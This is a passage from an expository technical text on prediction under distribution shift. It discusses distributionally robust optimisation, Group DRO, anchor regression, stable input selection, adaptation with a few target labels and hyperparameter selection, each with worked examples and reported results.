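A ball of moderate size helps only if real shifts resemble the worst distribution in it, and on tabular data they often do not. In the 2026 journal version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang and colleagues extended the WhyShift testbed of Liu and colleagues to 172 source-target pairs and compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model and how it was tuned than on the ambiguity set or its radius.

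*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a 2024 talk by Namkoong, describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models trained on census data. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, the measure closest to its objective. The researchers also took the worst-case distribution found by one DRO method and trained tree ensembles on it. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but accuracy over the states as a whole fell a lot. This worst-case distribution was harder than most of the real targets and did not resemble them.

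Results on five other tabular datasets are also mixed. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that receive no group labels. One of them, CVaR-DRO, minimises the average loss over a fixed share of cases, those with the highest losses.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
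| ERM, XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 69.0% | 43.2% |

Chi-squared DRO gained about three points over the ERM network in the worst group but lost two on average, while the Kullback–Leibler version did worse than the ERM network on both. XGBoost, which was trained without any robust method, beat two of the three DRO methods in the worst group. A likely reason for these weak results is that DRO gives extra weight to cases with high loss, including those with wrong labels or unpredictable outcomes.

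*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its DRO-type training algorithm, ALSO, performed best on more of the 14 tabular datasets than standard training or any of the other DRO methods tested. The researchers chose datasets that should suit DRO, with marked shifts between training and test data, rare classes or extreme outcomes.

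### Group DRO

Analysts who know which subgroups a model is likely to fail can use a much smaller ambiguity set. Group DRO divides the training data into groups and considers only mixtures of them. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. The objective is therefore

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\hat R^g(f),$$

where $\hat R^g$ is the average loss in group $g$.

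*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that makes this practical for large networks. Every group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights sum to 1. At each step the algorithm draws a training case, multiplies its group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that case and $\eta$ a small constant, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the case's loss, scaled by $q_g$. With four equally weighted groups and $\eta=0.1$, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight from 0.25 to 0.29. Groups with persistently high losses come to dominate training. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which made training unstable. The new algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

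Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds for this study. The smallest of its four groups has only 56 training images, all of waterbirds on land. The researchers also used CelebA and MultiNLI. The smallest group in CelebA is 1,387 images of blond men, out of 162,770 images. The smallest group in MultiNLI is 1,521 sentence pairs that contain a negation word and in which the first sentence implies the second.

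Each network was trained in up to three ways: to convergence with the usual settings, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, or for only a few passes through the data.

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
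| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, empirical risk minimisation and Group DRO both classified nearly every training case correctly, including those in the smallest groups. When the loss is close to zero in every group, so are the average and the maximum, and Group DRO has almost nothing to improve. The errors appear only on new cases from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does not help in this situation, although it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points.

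A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every training example, so it gets some of them wrong. With ERM, those errors fall in the small groups, which hardly affect the average. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy to 35.7% even on the training data, while Group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. The regularisation that made Group DRO work therefore lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy further.

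Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 examples and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only about one point.

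### Balancing the groups

A simpler way to use group labels is to draw training cases from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with Group DRO after tuning the penalty and stopping time for each method.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Balanced sampling, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
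| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balancing achieved most of the improvement. Group DRO gained a further 3.4 and 5.6 points, about 2 and 1.5 standard errors respectively, so chance may account for part of these gains. On Waterbirds, balancing also had higher average accuracy than group DRO, 95.1% against 93.5%. Balancing clearly failed on MultiNLI, where its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than ERM's. Equal sampling does not adjust for how hard each group is, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

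Kirichenko and colleagues' later results suggest that balancing can match Group DRO on both text and images when applied only to the final layer. Hill and colleagues' 2025 experiments also suggested that retraining that layer works because of balancing.

If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, fixed group weights can always reproduce Group DRO's solution, but finding them requires solving the worst-case problem. For neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. Suppose there are three candidate models and two groups. The first model has losses of 0 and 1, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 in both groups. Group DRO chooses the third. Under any weighting, either the first or the second has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimising a weighted average loss never selects the third.

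### Which shifts a grouping covers

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of its groups, so which shifts it covers depends on how the groups are defined. In Waterbirds, if every waterbird in the test data stood on land and every landbird on water, the test data would still be a mixture of the four training groups. Group DRO therefore covers even a complete reversal of the correlation between bird and background, provided that the test images in each group resemble the training images.

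Grouping the data by source offers much less protection. In the two-hospital example, any rule that uses $X_2$ has a higher error in the second hospital, where $X_2$ is noisier. Group DRO therefore returns the best rule for that hospital, with weights of 0.29 on $X_1$ and 0.71 on $X_2$. Where the relation between $X_2$ and the outcome is reversed, this rule has an error of 5.1, only slightly better than the pooled fit's 5.96. In Coloured MNIST, mixtures of the two usual training environments have flip rates between 0.1 and 0.2, far from the test rate of 0.9. Grouping the images by label and colour would cover every flip rate, but the analyst would have to know beforehand that colour is the unstable feature.

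A single model may also be unable to predict well for every group. Jeong, Kahng and Kim criticise Group DRO in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* for using one classifier across environments that differ substantially. Suppose patients have a 0.8 probability of a complication in one type of hospital and 0.2 in another. A model that isn't given the type of hospital minimises the larger of the two squared errors by predicting 0.5 for every patient, which is 0.3 away from the true probability in both types.

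### Error bounds when something is known about the shift

In many applications, people know something about a coming shift but not enough to define groups. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, asked how much such partial knowledge is worth. They compared ERM and Wasserstein DRO with robust satisficing, a method that replaces the radius with an acceptable loss $\tau$. Robust satisficing allows the expected loss to exceed $\tau$ under other distributions, but only in proportion to their distance $d$ from the training data, and it makes the rate of increase $k$ as small as possible:

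$$\min_{f,\,k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,d(Q,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } Q,$$

where $\hat P$ is the training data. A higher $\tau$ makes a smaller $k$ possible.

Suppose that moving a case by one unit changes its loss by at most $L$. If the target lies at a Wasserstein distance $d$ from the source, a model's expected loss can then rise by at most $Ld$ between them. This gives an upper bound on the excess loss of ERM, meaning its loss in the target minus the lowest loss achievable there. Li and colleagues derived similar bounds for the other two methods. All three also contain the difference between the lowest achievable losses in source and target, and a sampling error that shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$. The remaining terms are:

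| Method | Term for the shift | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,d$ | 0 |
| DRO | $L\,(d-r)$, or 0 if $r\ge d$ | $\Lambda_r$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k\,d$, with $k\le L$ | $\epsilon$ |

DRO shortens the distance but adds a penalty $\Lambda_r$, the most that the loss of the source's best model can increase within the ball. Robust satisficing lowers the multiplier but adds $\epsilon$, the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest possible training loss.

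Li and colleagues' claim that the robust methods do better than ERM applies only to the first term. $\Lambda_r$ can be as large as $Lr$, in which case DRO's two terms add up to at least $Ld$, which is no improvement over ERM.

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error, as the paper's simplest example shows. Each method chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. In the training data $z$ is always 1, so ERM chooses $x=1$. DRO makes the same choice for any radius below 1. If $z$ is 1.2 in the target data, both have an excess loss of 0.2, but the bound is 0.2 for ERM and 0.5 for DRO with radius $r=0.5$. Robust satisficing with $\epsilon=0.4$ chooses $x=0.6$. If $z$ is 2 in the target data, its bound is 1, the same as ERM's, but its actual loss is 0.2 and ERM's is 1. If $z$ is 0.5, robust satisficing has the higher loss, 0.7 against ERM's 0.5.

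The comparison between the two robust methods depends on what one knows:

- If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, the bounds favour DRO. Setting the radius to the known size removes the shift term. Robust satisficing has about the same penalty but keeps the term $kd$.
- If the direction is known but not the size, one has to guess the size. The bounds favour robust satisficing when the guess is much too low. With $k=0.4L$, for example, a guess of at most 60% of the true distance is sufficient. When the guess is correct or too high, DRO has the smaller shift term but generally the larger penalty, and the theory does not settle which total is smaller.
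- If the known direction is also the worst possible one, the bounds favour DRO again, unless the guess is far too low.

Li and colleagues tested this on a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Shortages cost more than leftovers, especially for the second product. Across 500 random directions of shift, with the size known, DRO generally had lower costs than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ERM. DRO's advantage over ERM depended on the direction, because DRO ordered more of the second product. This saved money when demand for that product rose, but could cost money when demand for the first product rose. The tests used a ball restricted to normal distributions with a different mean. Without that restriction, DRO with this kind of ball makes the same decision as ERM for this type of loss.

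In a second application, ten shops had to guess how much demand would rise. When the guess was far too low, robust satisficing had the lowest costs, and both robust methods generally beat ERM. When the guess was too high and early orders were cheap, DRO overstocked heavily and did much worse than ERM. When early orders were expensive, DRO eventually did better than robust satisficing. Running short is clearly the main danger in these inventory decisions, but a hospital that uses a prediction model developed elsewhere will seldom know the direction of the shift so well.

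### How large a shift can a model withstand?

If nobody can name a plausible radius, one can set a limit on the loss and calculate how large a shift would be needed to exceed it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a model as

$$I_y=\min_Q\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\big\},$$

where $R$ is the loss, $y$ is the limit and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger value means a more stable model. This is a way of evaluating a finished model, whereas DRO is a way of training one. It is also distinct from stability error.

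Consider two models with an average error rate of 10%. One has this error rate for every kind of patient, so no change in the mix of patients can raise it, and its stability is infinite. The other has an error rate of 2% for nine-tenths of patients and 82% for the rest. Its average reaches a limit of 20% when the share of difficult patients rises from 10% to 22.5%, and its stability is

$$0.225\ln\frac{0.225}{0.1}+0.775\ln\frac{0.775}{0.9}\approx0.067.$$

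Here $R$ is the expected error for each kind of patient. If we used the raw errors, each 0 or 1, the measure would depend only on the average error rate, so both models would have the same stability.

Computing the measure doesn't require a search over distributions. An equivalent formula is

$$I_y=\max_\lambda\big\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\},$$

which involves only one unknown number, and one can estimate the expectation by an average over the data. The smallest harmful shift multiplies the frequency of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, so it adds most weight to the cases with the highest losses.

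High limits are harder to assess because they depend on rare, very large losses. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimation error for a limit of $y=2$ shrinks roughly with $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. For $y=4$, the error shrinks with $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Namkoong and colleagues proved that no estimator can achieve a better rate across distributions with similar tails.

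Gradient-boosted trees and a random forest, both trained on data from 2015 to predict people's use of healthcare, were almost equally accurate on new cases from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. On this problem and one about queues, the most stable designs kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

The measure covers only shifts that change how common the existing kinds of case are. It excludes any distribution that includes cases impossible under the training distribution, because the divergence is then infinite. When $R$ is the expected error for each kind of patient, the calculation also assumes that this error stays the same in the target. The model with a 10% error rate for everyone then counts as perfectly stable, but a conditional shift could still make it fail at the next hospital.

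## How much accuracy does stability cost, and is there a middle course?

A stable rule leaves out unstable inputs, so it loses any accuracy they would have added where their relation to the outcome still holds. In the two-hospital example, with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=Y+u$, the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has an average error of 1 where nothing has changed, compared with 0.2 for the pooled fit, a difference of 0.8.

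### Break-even points

If only the variance $c$ of the noise in $X_2$ changes, the pooled fit has error $0.04+0.64c$, which stays below the stable rule's error until $c$ exceeds 1.5, six times its training average.

A reversed relation does far more damage, raising the pooled fit's error to 5.96. Suppose that a share $q$ of future hospitals have the reversed relation and the rest resemble the training hospitals. The pooled fit's average error is then $0.2+5.76q$, which exceeds 1 once $q$ is above about 14%. In general, the break-even share is

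$$q^*=\frac{G}{G+L},$$

where $G$ is the pooled fit's advantage over the stable rule at an unchanged hospital and $L$ is its disadvantage at a changed one. Milder changes have to be more common to justify the stable rule:

| Change at the affected hospitals | Pooled fit's error there | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ reverses its relation to $Y$ | 5.96 | 14% |
| Noise in $X_2$ rises to variance 4 | 2.6 | 33% |
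| $X_2$ becomes unrelated to $Y$ | 1.8 | 50% |

These shares matter only if the goal is low average error. A single hospital with any of these changes is enough to favour the stable rule when the goal is to limit error at the worst hospital. The choice therefore depends on how large a shift is likely to be, how often it will occur, and whether good results at most hospitals can make up for bad results at a few.

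A rule between the two extremes can have a lower average error than either. When 14% of hospitals have the reversed relation, both extreme rules have an average error of about 1, but a rule with weights of 0.70 on $X_1$ and 0.42 on $X_2$ has an average error of 0.70. Its error is 0.40 at unchanged hospitals and 2.57 at reversed ones. Finding these weights requires knowing the kind of change and its frequency, and analysts rarely know both.

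### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a compromise that requires less knowledge. They assume that future environments will differ in the same directions as the training environments, but perhaps by more. With $n_e$ cases in environment $e$ and a mean prediction error of $\bar r_e$ there, the method minimises

$$\sum_e\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big].$$

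The penalty discourages rules whose predictions are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. At $\gamma=1$ it disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. The "anchor" is the variable that identifies the environment. It can also be continuous, such as the date, but the theory requires that no other variable influences it.

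To see the method at work, suppose that the two hospitals have different habits. Let $X_2=Y+a+u$, where $u$ has variance 0.25 and $a$ is 0.5 at one hospital and $-0.5$ at the other, so the first orders more tests for the same severity. Anchor regression then gives $X_2$ a weight of

$$w_2=\frac{1}{1.25+0.25\gamma}$$

and $X_1$ the remaining $1-w_2$. The errors at new hospitals depend on how far their habits depart from the average:

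| $\gamma$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Error at $a=0.5$ (as in training) | Error at $a=1$ | Error at $a=2$ | Error at $a=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 3.52 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Infinite ($X_1$ alone) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, for linear models with shifts of this kind, the penalised error in a large sample equals the largest expected error over a range of shifts. The range in the example is $|a|\le0.5\sqrt\gamma$, so $\gamma=16$ gives the best protection against shifts up to four times as large as those in training. This is why the lowest error in each column occurs at the $\gamma$ whose range just reaches that shift. The rule that uses $X_1$ alone is never the best in the table because it also protects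 against shifts that never happen.

The method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which the training environments determine which directions of shift are covered, whereas an ordinary Wasserstein ball treats all directions alike. It is also easy to compute by centring the data, adding to each variable $\sqrt\gamma-1$ times its mean in that environment, and running ordinary least squares.

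A second example, from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, shows that even the true causal effect can be too cautious for prediction. An unobserved variable $H$ influences both the input and the outcome:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor $A$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and both noises have variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67 because $X$ also carries information about $H$. If $A$ is 1.8 in a new environment, the expected squared error is 5 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression with $\gamma=5$. Least squares does better than the causal coefficient up to a shift of 2, which is twice the size of the training shifts. It also did better at every size of shift in a variant where the shift acts on $H$ instead.

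Anchor regression protects only against shifts in means. In the original two-hospital example, the hospitals differ in the noise of $X_2$ but have the same means, so the penalty is zero for every linear rule. Anchor regression then returns the pooled fit for any $\gamma$, and its guarantee does not cover a reversed relation.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested the method on about 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They also developed a version for boosted trees, which lacks the linear version's guarantee. One task was to predict creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The tree version reduced squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, the least similar to the rest. On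 some databases, a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match these small gains.

The gains depend on choosing $\gamma$ well, which is difficult without target data. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and chose the $\gamma$ that gave the best average performance on the left-out databases. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most unusual ones. The training databases can only show how large past shifts were. The best $\gamma$ for the linear version also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. Making that penalty ten times stronger made the best $\gamma$ about ten times smaller, so prior knowledge about the size of future shifts is not enough to set $\gamma$.

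### Keeping every stable input

A stable rule loses more accuracy than necessary if it leaves out useful inputs. For example, methods that look for the direct causes of an outcome exclude all its effects, even though some effects may have the same relation to it everywhere.

Suppose that the two original hospitals also measure a blood marker $Z=Y+z$, where the noise $z$ has variance 1 at every hospital. Using $Z$ alongside $X_1$ halves the stable rule's error from 1 to 0.5. The pooled fit improves less, from 0.2 to 0.17, because $X_2$ already provides most of the information that $Z$ would add. The stable rule's extra error therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.33. It now outperforms the pooled fit once $c$ passes 1 instead of 1.5, or once 8% of hospitals have the reversed relation instead of 14%.

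Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call the best set of such inputs the stable blanket. To find it in a known causal diagram, one first removes every effect of the outcome that the shifts act on directly, and everything those effects influence. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining inputs that, once known, makes the rest uninformative about the outcome. It contains the outcome's causes, its remaining effects, and the other causes of those effects. Pfister and colleagues proved that it has the lowest squared error of any set of inputs for which the expected outcome is the same function of those inputs in all environments. The proof assumes that shifts do not act directly on the outcome and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and the inputs.

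Analysts seldom have a complete causal diagram, so Pfister and colleagues propose stabilised regression, which fits a model to each of many subsets of inputs. It discards the subsets whose relation to the outcome appears to differ between training environments, then averages the predictions of the most accurate remaining models. With more than about 15 inputs, trying every subset takes too long, so the method first screens the inputs and then samples perhaps 1,000 subsets.

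Stabilised regression was tested on 1,000 simulated systems, with shifts in the test environments up to ten times as large as those in training. In 542 systems, all the inputs useful for prediction were stable, and most methods performed about equally well. In the other 458, stabilised regression had the lowest errors. Anchor regression, with $\gamma$ chosen by comparing the training environments, failed there because the test shifts were larger than those the chosen $\gamma$ protected against.

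The same paper shows that pooled least squares needs no correction when shifts in the training environments become very large, because its coefficients on inputs outside the stable blanket then tend to zero. In the example with different habits, setting $a$ to 5 and $-5$ instead of 0.5 and $-0.5$ reduces the pooled weight on $X_2$ from 0.67 to 0.04. Large differences in averages act as extra noise in $X_2$, which makes it a poor predictor even in the merged data.

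### Three ways to remove an unstable relation

Selecting inputs is a crude way to achieve stability, because an input may contain both stable and unstable information. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) sorts stable methods into three levels by how precisely they can remove the unstable information.

Methods at the first level choose which observed inputs to use. This can mean adding an input as well as dropping one. In a well-known case, a model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The hospital had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, a model that used this information would have been stable under changes in admission policy. (It would still have been little use for deciding whom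 to admit, since at that point nobody knows who will go to intensive care.)

At the second level, a model predicts what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, which removes every influence on that variable. Suppose that patients with higher severity $Y$ receive a higher dose $D$ of a drug, but the strength of this relation varies between hospitals. A blood marker $M$ rises with severity and falls by one unit per unit of the drug, so $M=Y-D+\text{noise}$. Neither $D$ nor $M$ has a stable relation to severity. A model that takes both as ordinary inputs is also unstable, because it still uses the dose as evidence of severity, so a first-level method has to ignore both. But $M+D$ equals $Y$ plus noise at every hospital, so a second-level method can add back the drug's effect and predict severity from the corrected marker.

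Third-level methods can remove a single influence on a variable and keep the others. They retain the most information but need the strongest assumptions. Using them requires knowing the causal diagram and which of its relations may change, whereas first-level rules need only the observed data. The training data may also not be enough to estimate the quantities that third-level methods require.

Even the most precise method loses some accuracy. For linear models with normal noise, Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that a stable rule has the same error in every environment the diagram covers. The best rule for a particular environment does better when the unstable relation is strong there. Its error approaches zero as that relation strengthens, so the stable rule loses the most accuracy by comparison where the unstable input would have been most useful.

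They also simulated uncertainty about future environments by drawing the coefficient of an unstable relation from a normal distribution centred on its training value and varying the standard deviation. The rule that used the unstable relation predicted better on average as long as the standard deviation was below about 3.1, which agrees with the break-even calculation that expecting moderate shifts favours this rule on average. However, its worst error was higher than the stable rule's at every standard deviation they tried.

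The result was similar on real data. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals (on a square-root scale) from the weather, training random forests on one season and testing them on the other three. The unstable model used temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. A search for inputs with a stable relation to rentals kept only humidity and wind speed.

| | All four inputs | Stable inputs only |
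|---|---|---|
| Median squared error, same season | 37 | 41 |
| Average squared error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of squared errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model had much more even errors and avoided the worst failures, but it predicted less accurately in a typical new season. This was so even though the search for stable inputs used data from all four seasons, which a real forecaster would not have. Four seasons are also very few environments from which to judge what is typical.

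### A few labelled examples from the target

Even a small number of labelled cases from the target can replace guesses about the shift with evidence. The simplest approach is to fit a local model but penalise departures from the imported one. Londschien and colleagues do this by minimising

$$\sum_{i\in\text{target}}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\alpha\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_{\text{source}}$ contains the imported coefficients. A large $\alpha$ keeps the imported model almost unchanged, while a small one lets the local data decide. For most of their main databases, the external data were worth between 1,500 and 15,000 local patients, and they no longer helped once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. At the children's hospital, when predicting creatinine or lactate, they were worth only about 100.

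One can also train several models on the source data, each with a different set of inputs, and use the target examples to find out which works best. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when this is worthwhile for linear regression. Causal knowledge about which relations may have shifted reduces the number of input sets one has to consider.

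The answer depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target error between the best candidate and another one. Suppose that the best candidate is also the best possible rule for the target and that the noise in the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. If $\Delta$ is small, the difference between the two models' squared errors on a single patient has mean $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of about $2\sigma\sqrt\Delta$. Over $n$ patients, the average difference exceeds two standard errors when

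$$n\ge\frac{16\sigma^2}{\Delta}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, a margin of 0.1 takes about 160 patients to detect, and a margin of 0.01 about 1,600. Having more candidates makes it more likely that some poor model looks good by chance, so with $k$ candidates the margin has to be of order $\log k/n$.

Kostin and colleagues designed a procedure that achieves this. It divides the target examples into two halves and fits an ordinary regression to the first. It drops any candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's, and returns the regression itself if no candidates remain. This protects against imported models that are worse than one fitted only to target data. The procedure then uses the second half to form a weighted average of the remaining candidates, drops those that are far from the average, and repeats this step until the list stops changing. Choosing the candidate with the lowest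 error on the target examples has a weaker general guarantee, with an extra error of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. For $\log k=2$ and $n=100$, that is 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the procedure, ignoring constants.

The procedure matches the accuracy of the best candidate if the margins are large enough, there are plenty of source data and that candidate is close to the best linear rule for the target. It also needs a minimum number of target examples, which grows slightly faster than the number of inputs $d$. Its error above that of the best linear rule is never worse than order $d/n$, the rate for a regression fitted to the target examples alone. Without causal knowledge, the candidates must cover all $2^d$ sets of inputs, so $\log k$ is about $0.69d$ and the term $\log k/n$ is of the same order as $d/n$. Such a long list is therefore not guaranteed to improve on that regression unless the procedure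 can quickly rule out most of the candidates.

A matching lower bound shows that no procedure can avoid the need for a margin. Suppose there are two candidates and $n$ is less than a small constant divided by $\Delta$. Then for any algorithm, there are source and target distributions for which its excess error is at least $\Delta/8$ with probability at least some fixed constant, even with unlimited source data. The target examples are too few to distinguish which candidate is better, so an algorithm that must choose one may choose the worse one. The bound settles how the required sample size depends on $\Delta$, but Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor $\log k$ is necessary.

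The simplest example has two causes of the outcome and two effects. One effect keeps its relation to the outcome, while the other shifts by $t$ in the target. A model that uses all four inputs has a target error of $1/3+t^2/9$, the stable blanket has an error of $1/2$, and the causes alone have an error of 1. The full model is therefore best for shifts below about 1.22. Near that value, the full model and the stable blanket have almost the same error, so telling which is better takes the most data, but choosing the wrong one adds little error. In simulations with only four target examples, the procedure did worse than the stable blanket at medium shifts, especially with a long list of candidates. With eight examples it came much closer, and at large shifts it found the stable blanket even when the list contained every set of inputs.

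Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lamps, polarisers and sensors whose causal structure is known. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from eight other measurements after a change to the device caused a strong shift. The pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The procedure reached a low error with few target examples, and as their number grew it did better than choosing the candidate with the lowest error.

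A second test used photographs from inside the tunnel as inputs and 21 linear models fitted to CLIP features as candidates. Some models used ordinary pooled fitting and others used IRM or Group DRO. When trained on all three source environments, the three methods produced very similar models with high errors in the target. Unlike the new procedure, choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples sometimes gave a worse result than fitting a model to those examples alone.

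A third dataset recorded the activity of ten genes, and the task was to predict one from the other nine. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs, probably because many unmeasured genes influence the measured ones. Causal knowledge could not rule out any of the 512 possible sets, so the procedure had to start from all of them.

For the genes, the researchers chose the target with the largest shift, and the shift in the sensor test was also strong. Their theory predicts wide margins in such cases, so these tests favour the procedure more than a typical move between similar hospitals would. They also set the procedure's two tuning constants by a rule of thumb that may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

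## When methods are tuned alike, which predicts better in new environments?

Every fitting method has settings to choose, such as penalty strength, learning rate or number of training steps. If one has labelled cases from the target environment, one can try several settings and keep those that predict best there. Otherwise, one must choose them using only the training environments, and how one does this can determine which method predicts best in the target.

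### Choosing settings without target data

In the two-hospital example, the pooled fit has an error of 0.2 on fresh patients from the training hospitals, compared with 1 for $X_1$ alone. Validation on these patients therefore always sets IRM's penalty strength $\lambda$ to 0, which makes IRM identical to ERM.

Leaving out a whole hospital may not help. Suppose the noise in $X_2$ has variances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 in three training hospitals. A model fitted to pooled data from any two has an error of at most 0.31 in the third, far below 1. Only a hospital with a much larger change, such as a reversed relation, would favour a strong penalty, and the analyst has no data from such a hospital.

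Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three selection rules using DomainBed, a testbed they built for image classification:

- Pooled validation sets aside some cases from every training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-out validation omits one training environment at a time, averages the accuracies on the omitted environments, and retrains on all of them with the best settings.
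- Oracle selection uses labelled cases from the test environment. Nobody can do this in the situation of interest, but it shows whether a method has good settings to find.

On Coloured MNIST, whether IRM or ERM scores higher depends on the rule for choosing their settings. With pooled validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over runs that each tested on a different environment. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM had much better settings available, but pooled validation did not find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

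Leave-one-out validation did worse than pooled validation in DomainBed, even though it seems closer to the real task. ERM's average accuracy over seven datasets was 63.8% with leave-one-out validation and 67.0% with pooled validation. Most of this difference comes from Coloured MNIST, and the average drop on the other six datasets was 0.8 points. Leave-one-out validation may do worse because it tunes a model trained on fewer environments than the final one.

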